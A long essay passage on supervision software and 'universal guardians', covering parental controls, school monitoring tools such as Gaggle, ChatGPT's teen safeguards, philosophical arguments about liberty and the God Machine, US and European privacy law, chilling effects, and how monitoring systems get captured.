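Many children use phones and laptops with software that filters what they see, limits when they can use the device or reports on what they write. This supervision is milder than the electronic tags that courts put on people they have convicted or charged. Nobody suspects the children of anything, and a parent, school or company chose the software for them. In these respects, they resemble the people a universal guardian would cover more than people with tags do. However, most of this software is meant to protect its users from pornography, bullying, compulsive use or self-harm, rather than to prevent catastrophic misuse.

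Many parents say they restrict or monitor their children's use of technology. According to a figure cited by the Oxford Internet Institute, 70 per cent of British parents of 3- to 17-year-olds use technology to control what their child can reach online. The Digital Wellness Lab reports that 72 per cent of parents of children aged 5 to 11 use parental controls to limit time on devices, and 49 per cent look at call records or text messages.

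### Whether filters prevent harm

Przybylski and Nash (2018), in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, compared children whose parents used an internet filter with children whose parents did not. Their first study used interviews from 2010 with 13,176 children aged 11 to 16 and their parents in 25 countries, nearly all in the European Union. For the second, they surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their parents, and registered their analysis plan before collecting the data. The table shows the share of children who had seen each kind of material in the past year (Europe) or six months (Britain), calculated from the published counts.

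| Material seen online | Europe, no filter | Europe, filter | Britain, no filter | Britain, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 17% | 12% | 36% | 32% |
| Intimate body parts | 12% | 8% | 26% | 26% |
| People having sex | 13% | 9% | 20% | 23% |
| Violent pornography | 4% | 2% | 7% | 14% |
| Any of these | 23% | 16% | 39% | 39% |

In the European data, about 15 households would have to use a filter to keep one more child from seeing such material for a year. Przybylski and Nash had decided that a filter would be useful if that number was below ten. Filter use accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of the variation in what children saw.

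Age may explain part of even this small effect. Younger children were more likely to have a filter (29 per cent of 11-year-olds, against 15 per cent of 16-year-olds) and much less likely to have seen sexual material (7.5 against 35 per cent). If filters had no effect and the age groups were of equal size, these age differences alone would produce a gap of about 3 percentage points, nearly half of the gap in the table.

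In Britain there was no overall gap, but children in filtered homes were about twice as likely to have seen violent pornography. The filters probably did not cause this. Some parents may have switched them on after finding out what their child was watching.

Most of this research is similarly uncertain. Of 30 studies on the outcomes of parental controls published between 2010 and 2021, 17 reported benefits and 12 reported no change. Six found that the controls limited children's opportunities, such as socializing online, and eight found harm, such as family conflict. Some studies reported more than one kind of outcome. Twenty of the 30 were surveys, which cannot show whether the controls caused the outcome.

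An experiment in Chile provides clearer evidence. Gallego, Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2020) sent weekly text messages to randomly chosen parents. Messages that told parents how much their child had been using the internet reduced that use by 6 to 10 per cent. Helping parents install control software had no significant effect. One possible reason is that informed parents can talk to their child or take the laptop away, while the software controls only the device it runs on.

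### How children respond

Ghosh and colleagues (2018) read 736 reviews that children aged 8 to 19 wrote about 37 online safety apps. Seventy-six per cent of the reviews gave the app one star. The children complained that the apps were too restrictive, invaded their privacy and damaged their relationship with their parents. They were more positive about apps that gave them some control over their behaviour. People who write reviews are often unusually annoyed, but that alone would not explain why parents gave the apps significantly higher ratings.

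In a separate survey of 215 parents and their teenage children, the same research group found that monitored teenagers had more often been victims of online abuse and had more problems with their peers. Here too, the problems may have begun before the parents installed the app. Miltuze and colleagues (2020) partly addressed this by following Latvian children for a year. Children with parental controls were more likely to develop compulsive internet use, while clear rules and a good relationship with their parents were associated with a lower risk. The researchers blamed overly strict parenting, and the software may have been only a symptom of it.

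Supervision can also make people secretive. Stattin and Kerr (2000) surveyed 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents and found that parents learned more from what their children chose to tell them than from checking up on the children. A parent who installs a monitoring app might therefore end up knowing less than before if the child stops confiding in them. Guardians for adults carry a similar risk, because the police often hear about a planned attack from someone the attacker has talked to, and people who are monitored might talk less.

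### Restricting and coaching

A coaching tool offers advice or asks a question, and leaves the decision to the user. Few safety apps for teenagers coach, so there is little evidence on how well coaching would work. Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) examined 75 of these apps and found that 89 per cent of their features let parents monitor or restrict the teenager. Hardly any helped teenagers regulate their own behaviour or helped families discuss it.

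AI makes coaching easier to build. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of the chatbot that detects when a student seems to be taking a shortcut on homework and steers them towards working through the problem step by step. Writing for Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families, Torney and Radesky ask in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how easily a frustrated teenager could still get the answer by switching modes or logging out.

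Even people who choose a restriction can find it hard to keep. Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked 467 adult volunteers, who had nothing to hide, to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. On average, the participants' attention and mental health improved, but only about a quarter of them kept the block on for at least ten days.

### Few people switch the tools on

The high figures for parental controls come from surveys that ask about any control on any device. Far fewer people use any one tool. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Instagram, that lawyers showed to a Californian jury in August 2026. Adoption had reached 1.8 per cent for Take a Break, which reminds users to stop scrolling, and 8.7 per cent for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night.

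When Meta launched Take a Break reminders in 2021, it announced that more than 90 per cent of teenagers who set them kept them on. At an adoption rate of 1.8 per cent, about 16 users in every 1,000 set the reminders and kept them on. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted in court that Meta had not disclosed the low adoption rate. He could not recall whether Meta had ever published the share of teenage accounts with parental controls turned on. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate in 2024 that about 200,000 parents used Snapchat's supervision tools, while the app had around 20 million teenage users in the US.

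One obstacle is the time it takes to set up the tools. For Parent Zone's *Are online safety tools giving us false hope?*, researchers tried to activate every safety tool on eight services, including Instagram, TikTok and WhatsApp. This took an average of 79 minutes per service, or more than ten hours in all.

Defaults remove this obstacle, but companies can have reasons to avoid them. A former Meta data scientist testified that managers refused to turn on Quiet Mode automatically for younger teenagers, and that turning on safety features by default would have reduced time spent on the app. Meta says it later made these features the default in its accounts for teenagers. The agreement described in AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control* would also require Meta to stop notifications at night and during school hours and to make parental controls easier to use.

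Getting more parents to supervise may not help much. Testimony at another trial, in Los Angeles in February 2026, revealed Project MYST, an internal Meta study run with the University of Chicago that surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents. According to ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026), the study found that time limits and restricted access had little effect on compulsive use, and that teenagers who had been through stressful events were worse at regulating their use. Because this was a survey, it shows only that supervised teenagers were not doing noticeably better than others. Supervision may still have helped some of them if their parents stepped in because they were already struggling.

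Optional supervision also misses children whose parents never sign up. In February 2026, Instagram announced that it would notify supervising parents about signs of self-harm. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Fortune (2026) that all children deserve protection, whether or not their parents have enrolled. Children with absent or hostile parents may need help most, and those parents may be the least likely to enrol.

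### Monitoring by schools

Many American schools monitor students without leaving the choice to families. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that thousands of school districts use products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to search what students write on school accounts and devices. Gaggle's algorithm scans students' documents, emails and chats around the clock and passes anything suspicious to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think it is serious. In an emergency, they phone a school official and may contact the police if nobody answers.

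School monitoring of student laptops is centralized, even though it runs on personal devices. Each laptop belongs to one student, but an outside company judges what is on it, school staff receive the alerts, and the student cannot turn the system off.

The best public figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained the district's records. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 were about homework. One student said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

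If about one Gaggle alert in three was worth attention, Gaggle's alerts were right far more often than those of the imagined detector of mass murderers would be, mainly because distress and bullying are so common among teenagers. Gaggle also only had to flag possible problems, which a school counsellor could then look into.

In one case, the monitoring software Gaggle flagged a photography class's work for nudity and deleted the pictures from the students' online storage. The school called the students to the principal's office. Some of them could show that the alarm was false, but only because they had copies on their own devices.

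GoGuardian, another widely used product, makes similar mistakes. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, mentions records in which monitoring software flagged students for visiting pages with the text of Genesis or *Romeo and Juliet*.

The number of students such a system flags depends heavily on how a district uses it. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, in one year, about 10 per cent of the district's enrolment. At the district's arts school it flagged about one in four, perhaps because young writers and artists deal with dark subjects. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 alerts in four years, or roughly one a year for every 800 students, though less serious alerts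 may have gone to other staff.

### Arrests and lives saved

A Vancouver counsellor defended even mistaken alerts because they gave her a reason to meet students she did not know. Other alerts have led to police involvement. In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle flagged the message on her school account, and the police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her, and she could not speak to her parents until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

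Gaggle's chief executive said that the school should have used the alert as "a teachable moment". But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left the school little freedom to do that. State law can therefore determine whether an alert leads to a conversation or a night in jail.

In Polk County, the alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations for psychiatric examination, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of these hospitalizations may have saved a life. A lawyer for the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, says many children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging.

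Monitoring can also reveal secrets that endanger nobody. The Knight Institute cites a report that found monitoring had disclosed private details about students' sexuality. Newsday describes how reporters asked for records on school monitoring and were mistakenly sent almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, with the names left in, which anyone with the link could read. In at least six cases, students who had written about being gay or transgender, or about their gender identity, may have been outed to school staff.

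School officials in Lawrence say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle's estimate that it saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, or more than 1,100 a year, is hard to believe. Roughly 2,000 Americans of school age die by suicide each year, and Gaggle covers about one student in eight, so one would expect about 250 deaths a year among its students. The estimate could be right only if, without Gaggle, these students would be more than five times as likely as others to kill themselves. The company is probably counting many students who were in serious distress but would have survived anyway.

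Some of the alerts may still have saved lives. To find out how many, researchers could compare suicides and hospital admissions in districts that adopted the software at different times. A 2023 study by RAND, an American research institute, found little evidence of benefits or harms.

### Alerts without transcripts

ChatGPT's parental controls avoid some of these problems by telling parents much less. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that a parent or teenager invites the other to link accounts, and the other must accept. The parent can then set hours when the chatbot is unavailable, or turn off features such as memory and image generation. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent is notified.

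Under OpenAI's parental controls, parents cannot read their teenager's chats. If software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team reviews the case and alerts the parent if it finds acute distress. The team shares only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe. OpenAI admits that some alarms will be false and that a determined user can get around the safeguards.

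OpenAI has since extended the alerts to eating disorders and violence. Since July 2026, it has told linked parents when it deactivates their child's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). This gives OpenAI an option between closing an account silently and referring the user to the police. The Tumbler Ridge shooter may still have been a minor when OpenAI closed her account. Under the new rule, her mother might have received a warning, but only if the two had linked their accounts.

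Torney and Radesky point out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive or how often the system fails to send one. OpenAI now relies less on parents signing up. Its software estimates users' ages and applies stricter settings to anyone who seems to be under 18. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age. O'Leary told Fortune (2026) that the aim was to make the product safe "even if you don't use parental controls".

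The trusted contact feature for adults grew out of the alerts to parents. Before the contact receives an alert, the chatbot encourages the user to get in touch with them and suggests ways to start the conversation. The contact can withdraw from the role at any time. The design works for someone in distress because the user has chosen a person they would want to hear from.

### What carries over to adults who mean harm

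Some of the benefits of supervising children do not carry over to adults. A parent usually loves the child, knows them well enough to recognize a joke, and has the authority to take away a phone. A stranger who receives an alert about an adult is not in that position. Parents can also use monitoring apps far more gently than abusive partners use similar software on adults' phones. And children themselves want to avoid many of the dangers, such as harassment by strangers.

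Blunt restrictions also do less harm to children than to adults. ChatGPT is about to stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless. Few teenagers need this information, but many locksmiths, police officers and security engineers do.

Few adults should be expected to use optional tools either, and attackers are likely to use them even less. Monitoring adults should also produce false alarms, since they too make tasteless jokes and write violent stories. Whoever receives an alert about an adult will often know less about that person than a teacher or parent knows about a child.

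Self-harm alerts could still bring help to some dangerous adults. Peterson and Densley found in their database of American mass shootings that about 70 per cent of the attackers had been suicidal before or during the attack. A suicidal person might still accept help from a friend, and might have named that friend as a trusted contact when they were feeling better. A person who has spent a year calmly making a virus is much less likely to have named a contact, or to tell a chatbot that anything is wrong.

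## Whether a guardian costs less liberty than surveillance

Parents supervise children because children are immature, and courts supervise offenders because they have broken the law. Neither reason applies to the ordinary adults whom a universal guardian would cover. Its supporters could answer that no special reason is necessary, because a guardian that keeps what it sees to itself takes nothing from innocent people. The argument runs:

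1. People lose privacy only when somebody else learns something about them.
2. A local guardian tells nobody anything unless its user is dangerous.
3. So innocent people lose no privacy.
4. They have nothing else to lose.
5. So the guardian costs innocent people nothing.

Philosophers disagree about step 1. Suppose a doctor leaves a filing cabinet unlocked and nobody goes near it. On one view, the patients have lost no privacy, because nobody learned anything. On another, they have, because they lost control over who could read their files. A guardian doesn't reduce its users' privacy on the first view, but it may on the second if somebody else could access what it has seen.

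Step 2 is false for any guardian that reports and sometimes makes mistakes, because strangers would examine the lives of the innocent people it flagged. A guardian that only blocks avoids this, but *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) gives reasons to doubt that it would continue to only block. To tell crimes from lawful acts, a machine has to examine conduct that falls just short of a crime, which people often have strong reasons to keep private. A filter that blocks child abuse images, for example, also detects visits to legal pornography. Companies and governments would want such information. Once the machine is in place, they can also add functions to it, such as location tracking in a device meant only to stop cars from speeding.

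A guardian could still be far more private than Bostrom's freedom tag if its makers designed it well and left it alone. The larger mistake is in step 4, because people can lose liberty without losing any privacy.

### Secrecy, interference and power

Liberty may require at least three things. One is secrecy, meaning that others do not know what you are doing. Another is freedom from interference, meaning that nobody stops you. The political philosopher Philip Pettit adds non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere with you as they please, whether or not they use it.

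People can lose any of these without losing the others. A neighbour with binoculars takes away your secrecy but doesn't stop you from doing anything. A locked gate across a footpath stops walkers without identifying them. Pettit's example of domination is a slave whose kind owner could thwart all his plans but never does. Few people would call this slave free, even though he does as he likes.

A compulsory guardian on a woman's laptop might never block or report anything she does. She would then keep her secrecy, and nobody would have interfered with her. But she would lose her non-domination, because a ministry could change the guardian's rules overnight and make it block messages about a strike or an opposition rally. She could organize a rally only because the ministry allowed it.

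A guardian still takes away less of a user's liberty than a central monitor would. How much less depends on what the guardian could do if its rules changed. Someone who controls the lock on a DNA synthesizer can at worst stop people from making DNA, while someone who controls a guardian on every computer could stop them from reading, writing, paying for things or contacting each other. The guardian can therefore give its controllers more power than the lock does, even if the guardian has never blocked anything and the lock blocks something every day.

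### The God Machine

The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined something close to an ideal guardian in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine* (2012). Their God Machine is a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds. It intervenes only when someone is about to commit a grave wrong, such as murder or rape. The would-be murderer then changes his mind and believes he did so by himself. People can still lie and have affairs. Nobody finds out what the machine has seen or how often it has intervened.

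The God Machine makes no false accusations and misses no murderers. If it is still objectionable, better engineering alone cannot make a real guardian acceptable.

In a later defence, *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) compare the machine to the law, which also limits freedom without making people slaves. They accept that the machine goes further, because people can break a law and risk the punishment but cannot disobey the machine. They think the horror of the crimes it prevents justifies this.

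They also ask why so many people find the machine disturbing but are comfortable with an all-knowing God. Nobody complains that God violates their privacy, so perhaps there is no right to privacy for the machine to violate. The comparison is poor because believers trust God as perfectly good and answerable to nobody, whereas a guardian built by people would be subject to its manufacturer and a government, and a software update could change it.

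In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, the philosopher Sparrow uses Pettit's idea to argue that the God Machine takes away everyone's freedom, including that of people it never stops. The methods it uses on murderers could control anyone's motives for any purpose, so everyone is in the position of a slave with a kind owner. Sparrow makes an exception for limits that people place on themselves, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast to hear the Sirens safely. A commitment device that its owner can eventually remove would qualify for this exception.

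Police officers and judges also have power over everyone, but Pettit argues that such power does not dominate people if they share control of it, for example by voting and by challenging decisions in court. Persson and Savulescu likewise suggest that an elected assembly could review the God Machine. But they would keep some acts, such as torturing innocent people, on a permanent blacklist, and others on a permanent list of things people may do. If members of the assembly were about to change either list, the machine would change their minds. This would protect the public from a murderous majority, but it would also prevent the assembly from correcting a mistake in the lists. People would always need to be able to overrule a real guardian.

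### The freedom to fall

The philosopher John Harris has a different objection to the God Machine, which is that virtue requires a choice. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he argues that "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He draws on John Milton's poem *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made humans able to resist temptation but "free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that even God could not have made wrongdoing impossible and left people free.

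Persson and Savulescu answer with the case of someone who stays in a room because she wants to, not knowing that the door is locked. They argue that she stays freely, because the lock plays no part in her decision. In the same way, someone who never considers murder deserves as much credit under the God Machine as she would without it.

Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies that people can lose a freedom without ever trying to use it. If a government secretly cancels your passport, you lose the freedom to travel, even if you never try to travel and never find out. His other example is seriously ill people who keep a lethal dose of painkillers in case their suffering becomes unbearable. If the God Machine replaced the painkillers with sugar pills, it would take away their control over their own deaths, even if they all died naturally without trying to take the pills.

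The locked room example suggests that people under the God Machine could still deserve praise for behaving well, but the passport example shows that they would have lost an option. In a further reply, *Enharrisment* (2016), Persson and Savulescu accept that the God Machine does undermine freedom. The remaining question is whether the lost option was worth having. People have good reasons to want to travel or to control how they die, but not to want to commit murder.

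Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, finds that Harris does not adequately explain why the freedom to do wrong should matter more than preventing harm. He tries to support Harris with an Aristotelian reading, on which a good life requires choices that make a real difference to the world. Under the God Machine, no murder would happen, whatever anyone decided. But crime can also deprive its victims of things they need for a good life, such as their friends or their health.

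Harris's objection is especially weak against a guardian that prevents only catastrophic misuse. People could still commit almost any other crime, including ordinary murder, so they would have many chances to resist temptation. Persson and Savulescu similarly argue that people could still learn from mistakes such as evading tax. By contrast, a single engineered pandemic could kill millions of people and so end their freedom.

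A real guardian could also avoid interfering with its users' thoughts. Pugh distinguishes the freedom to choose an act from the freedom to carry it out. The God Machine takes away both, while a DNA synthesizer that blocks a dangerous job takes away only the second, so a user who wants to make a virus can keep wanting to or reconsider.

### Laws that nobody can break

Some machines make a crime impossible to commit, whereas ordinary policing discourages it. Rich calls such a machine an "impossibility structure" when a government requires it for everyone without first finding that a particular person is likely to offend. A device that automatically stopped every car at a red light would be one. A camera that photographs drivers who run red lights is not, because drivers can still run the light and pay the fine.

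Impossibility structures have advantages for liberty. If nobody can commit a crime, the police have no reason to stop innocent people on suspicion of it, and nobody goes to prison for it. Officers and prosecutors also cannot enforce the law selectively against people they dislike. Rich adds that such structures affect everyone equally, but this is true only if their mistakes do too. A guardian that misreads slang or treats chemists as suspicious would affect some people more than others.

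People have no legal right to commit crimes, but they often dislike perfect enforcement. In the 1970s, American regulators briefly required that new cars not start until the occupants had fastened their seat belts. Drivers complained of "Big Brotherism", and Congress forbade the requirement. Rich suggests that the public accepts some laws only because it expects the police to enforce them loosely. This is probably true of speed limits, but few people would want loose enforcement of a ban on biological weapons.

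A greater difficulty is that most crimes depend on what the offender was thinking, which a machine cannot measure directly. In a newspaper article quoted in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich accepts perfect prevention of crimes that require no guilty intent. He argues that perfect prevention of most other crimes "threatens our right to be free in our thoughts". This standard allows the alcohol interlock and the DNA screener but rules out a guardian that searches people's diaries for signs of murderous intent.

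Rich says the possible costs also include the loss of beneficial crimes and of debate about the law itself. Civil disobedience is the clearest example. In 1955, Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama, and her arrest set off a boycott that lasted more than a year. If a machine had kept black passengers out of those seats, she could not have refused to move or been arrested. People also often challenge a bad law by breaking it and defending themselves in court, which they cannot do if the law is unbreakable.

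Emergencies cause a similar problem. A court can excuse someone who broke a law to prevent a greater harm, but that doesn't help if a machine blocks the act. In January 2020, the virologist Zhang Yongzhen and his colleagues published the genome of the new coronavirus without official permission. The Chinese authorities closed his laboratory the next day, but scientists around the world were already using the genome to design tests and vaccines. A guardian that enforced the official restrictions would have delayed that work.

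No protest or emergency requires anyone to release a plague, so society would lose nothing if a guardian made that final act impossible. Society loses more when a guardian blocks earlier steps, such as publishing a genome or growing a virus, because these also have good uses. A guardian that blocks them would need to let a person overrule it quickly. Rich recommends that such systems keep a record of their decisions and give people a real opportunity to challenge them. To help in an outbreak, such an appeal would have to take minutes rather than months.

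### A search that reveals only crime

American judges have considered one kind of silent guardian, the police dog, for decades. In 1998, officers in Illinois stopped Roy Caballes for speeding. While one wrote a warning, another walked a drug-sniffing dog around the car. The dog signalled at the boot, where the officers found marijuana.

In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff of a car did not violate the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, because nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding things that are illegal to possess. A police officer who opens the boot sees everything inside, but a sniff is supposed to reveal only whether there are drugs. FindLaw's legal commentary *The Supreme Court Upholds Suspicionless Dog Sniffs* says that the dog may learn other private facts but does not pass them on.

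The same reasoning seems to permit a guardian that examines everything and reports only crimes, but it assumes that the detector is reliable. Justice David Souter cited tests in his dissent in which dogs gave false alarms between 12.5 and 60 per cent of the time. Because mass murderers are rare, most reports from even a far more accurate guardian would expose the lawful private lives of innocent people.

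Software that matches known abuse images resembles a drug-sniffing dog because possessing the images is a crime, so a match reveals only contraband. A guardian that infers a plot from someone's reading about viruses and ventilation systems differs because it also reveals reading that is legal and that the American constitution protects.

The Supreme Court has also protected homes and phones more than cars. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), it ruled that bringing a drug dog to someone's front porch was a search. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it decided unanimously that the police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, because a phone can hold the records of almost an entire life. The Court still allowed searches without a warrant in emergencies, such as when a suspect is texting an accomplice who may be about to set off a bomb. That exception depends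 on the facts of a particular case, whereas a guardian would examine every phone all the time.

American courts allow some searches of people who aren't suspected of anything, such as those at airports and drunk-driving checkpoints, if the purpose is safety rather than ordinary crime control. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected roadblocks that looked for drugs, but added that the police could almost certainly set one up to stop an imminent terrorist attack. A compulsory guardian would therefore have a better chance in court if it looked only for weapons of mass destruction. If the government later used it to find drugs as well, the legal case for requiring the guardian at all would be weaker.

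### When a company searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A company that scans its users' chats on its own initiative needs no warrant. If the government forces the company to scan them, the scan counts as a government search.

Some searches fall between these cases. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed, but did not require, railways to test some workers for alcohol and drugs. The justices still treated the tests as government searches, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing, made clear that it wanted the tests and asked to share the results, but they upheld the tests as a reasonable safety measure. Constitutional protection therefore gives judges a chance to examine a search but does not necessarily rule it out.

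The law on child sexual abuse images shows how much can depend on whether the government requires companies to search or only encourages them. Federal law obliges American companies to report the images they find but not to look for them, and courts have mostly treated the companies' scans as private searches. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had flagged four images attached to a man's email, and a police officer opened them although nobody at Google had. A federal appeals court ruled that the officer needed a warrant. Other appeals courts have ruled differently in similar cases.

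If Congress required guardians on every device, judges could review the law under the Fourth Amendment. If officials instead persuaded a few companies to install them by default, then to get the same review, users might have to prove that the companies were acting for the state. The voluntary version could therefore leave people with less legal protection, even though it seems to respect liberty more.

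### Proportionality in Europe

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with private life only if the law provides for it and it is necessary in a democratic society. European judges weigh how serious the interference is against what it achieves, and rely less on deciding whether something counts as a search.

European courts have also been more willing to find an interference with privacy even when nobody looks at the data. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that storing the DNA of people who had not been convicted interfered with their private lives, whatever the police did with it afterwards.

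Germany's highest court has ruled on a system even closer to a silent guardian, in which police cameras read the number plates of passing cars, compare them with a list of wanted vehicles and immediately delete those that do not match. In 2008, the court found no interference with the rights of drivers whose plates were deleted at once. In 2018, it reversed that view, reasoning that people in a free society should be able to travel without the state checking whether they are law-abiding. It still allowed the cameras, but only for a sufficiently weighty reason. By the same reasoning, a compulsory guardian would need a justification even if it never reported anything about its innocent users. Preventing mass death is about as weighty a reason as there could be, but the government would still have to show that the guardian was likely to help.

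In 2022, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled on a system that automatically checks airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. It noted that human review had found at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches. The court required a person to review each match, and ruled out self-learning software that could change its own criteria without human control. Many of the AI guardians people now imagine would have trouble meeting that condition.

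Proportionality could also support the case for guardians, because a measure is not necessary if a milder one would work equally well. If local guardians stopped as many attacks as central monitoring while exposing far less of people's lives, a European court could reject central monitoring as unnecessary. By the same reasoning, a lock on DNA synthesizers might make a guardian on every laptop unnecessary.

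### Whether people would still feel watched

Surveillance can also change the behaviour of people it is never used against. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid doing something lawful because they fear the consequences.

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how much of the internet the agency was monitoring. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney reports that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, then suddenly fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure. Reading the articles remained legal. News events also affect what people look up, but comparison articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar fall.

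Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar effect in Google searches. They had people rate 282 search terms for how likely each was to get someone into trouble, then tracked how often people searched for them in 11 countries. After the revelations, people searched less for terms they might have expected to attract the US government's attention. Outside the United States, searches for personally embarrassing terms fell too.

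Surveys suggest larger effects, although people do not always act as they predict. In a 2017 study, Penney asked roughly 1,200 American internet users how they would respond to government surveillance, and 62 per cent said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online.

Whether a local guardian would chill people less depends on what they are afraid of. If they fear the police, a guardian that sends nothing to the police should worry them less. But they would have to believe that it sends nothing, and most people cannot inspect the software on their phones. Penney has since argued, in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), that fear of punishment only partly explains chilling effects, and that people who feel watched also conform to what they think others expect of them. A guardian that judged everything its user wrote might have this effect even if nobody else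 saw its judgments.

There is some evidence that people dislike being judged by a machine more than by a person. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024) ran four experiments in which people remembered, experienced or imagined monitoring by a human or by an algorithm. In three of them, those monitored by an algorithm felt they had less autonomy. In the two that asked people to come up with ideas, they also performed worse. The loss of autonomy was smaller when the algorithm's stated purpose was to help people improve rather than to evaluate them. This is mildly encouraging for loyal assistants, but less so for a guardian whose purpose is to detect misuse by its user.

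The experiments did not test whether it matters where the judgment takes place. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same software, telling half that its verdicts stay on the device and half that a company receives them, and comparing what the two groups are willing to look up. A guardian might well inhibit people less than a central monitor in such a test. However, people can avoid a chatbot company's monitoring by closing the chat, while a universal guardian would be running whenever they used a phone.

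## Who controls the rules, and how each system can be captured

A monitoring system is captured when the people who control it use it for their own ends. Function creep occurs when a system is used for purposes beyond its original one. It can happen without capture, through decisions that are each lawful, public and reasonable on their own.

In 2004 BT, a British internet provider, began using a filter called Cleanfeed to block websites with child abuse images. In 2011 film studios asked the High Court in London to make BT block a site that helped people find pirated films, and the judge ordered BT to do so using the Cleanfeed technology. BT would probably not have built the filter for copyright alone, but extending it cost little.

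Function creep can also happen when data stays on people's own devices. Singapore's contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, recorded on each phone which other phones had been nearby, and the government promised to use the records only against Covid-19. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could order people to hand them over, and had already sought them in a murder case. Parliament then limited such requests to serious crimes, a use that many people would accept but that users had not agreed to.

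### Five possible captors

| Who takes control | What a central monitor gives them | What a population of guardians gives them |
|---|---|---|
| A government | Everyone's records, searchable for any purpose | Power to block or report on every device, if it can dictate the updates |
| A company | Its users' data, and the power to cut them off | Power to block, and data if the guardians report |
| An insider | Whatever their login opens, including records of people they know | Little, unless they can change an update |
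| An intruder | A copy of the records in a single theft | One device at a time, or all of them through a poisoned update |
| An abusive partner | Little, unless they work there | Close surveillance of one person, through a device they can pick up |

Some of the best evidence on what a government gains from monitoring comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched records of police contracts for facial recognition with news reports of local unrest, and found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. The paper then used the weather to test whether the technology worked, since people protest more on fine days. Fine weather produced less additional unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software, for commercial customers as well as the state. Catching protesters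 or frightening people into staying at home would each help a government stay in power, and the study does not settle which of these the cameras did.

A government can also control the guardians on people's own devices. In 2017 the authorities in Ürümqi, the capital of China's Xinjiang region, told residents to install an app called Jingwang Weishi on their phones. The app compared the files on each phone with a list of forbidden ones, prompted the owner to delete any matches and sent information about the phone to a server.

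Insiders have repeatedly abused central systems for personal reasons. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general listed 12 cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's interception systems. One man had targeted the telephone numbers of nine women over about five years. Another employee looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access. Some were caught only because they confessed, for example before a lie-detector test, so there may have been many more cases. The Associated Press found in 2016 that American police officers had been fired or suspended, or had resigned, more than 325 times in three years for misusing confidential databases. Some had looked up romantic partners, neighbours or journalists.

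Companies can also be tempted to misuse their access to data. In 2022, ByteDance, which then owned TikTok worldwide, admitted that employees had obtained journalists' location data while trying to find the source of leaks.

Intruders can turn a lawful surveillance system against the state that wanted it. In 2004 and 2005, unknown hackers tapped the mobile phones of about a hundred people in Greece, including the prime minister. They used interception functions that the manufacturer had built into the network's equipment for police use.

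### Whether guardians are safer because they are many

Supporters of individual guardians can correctly argue that an attacker would have to break into a billion devices, instead of one data centre, only if the devices do not all accept updates from the same source.

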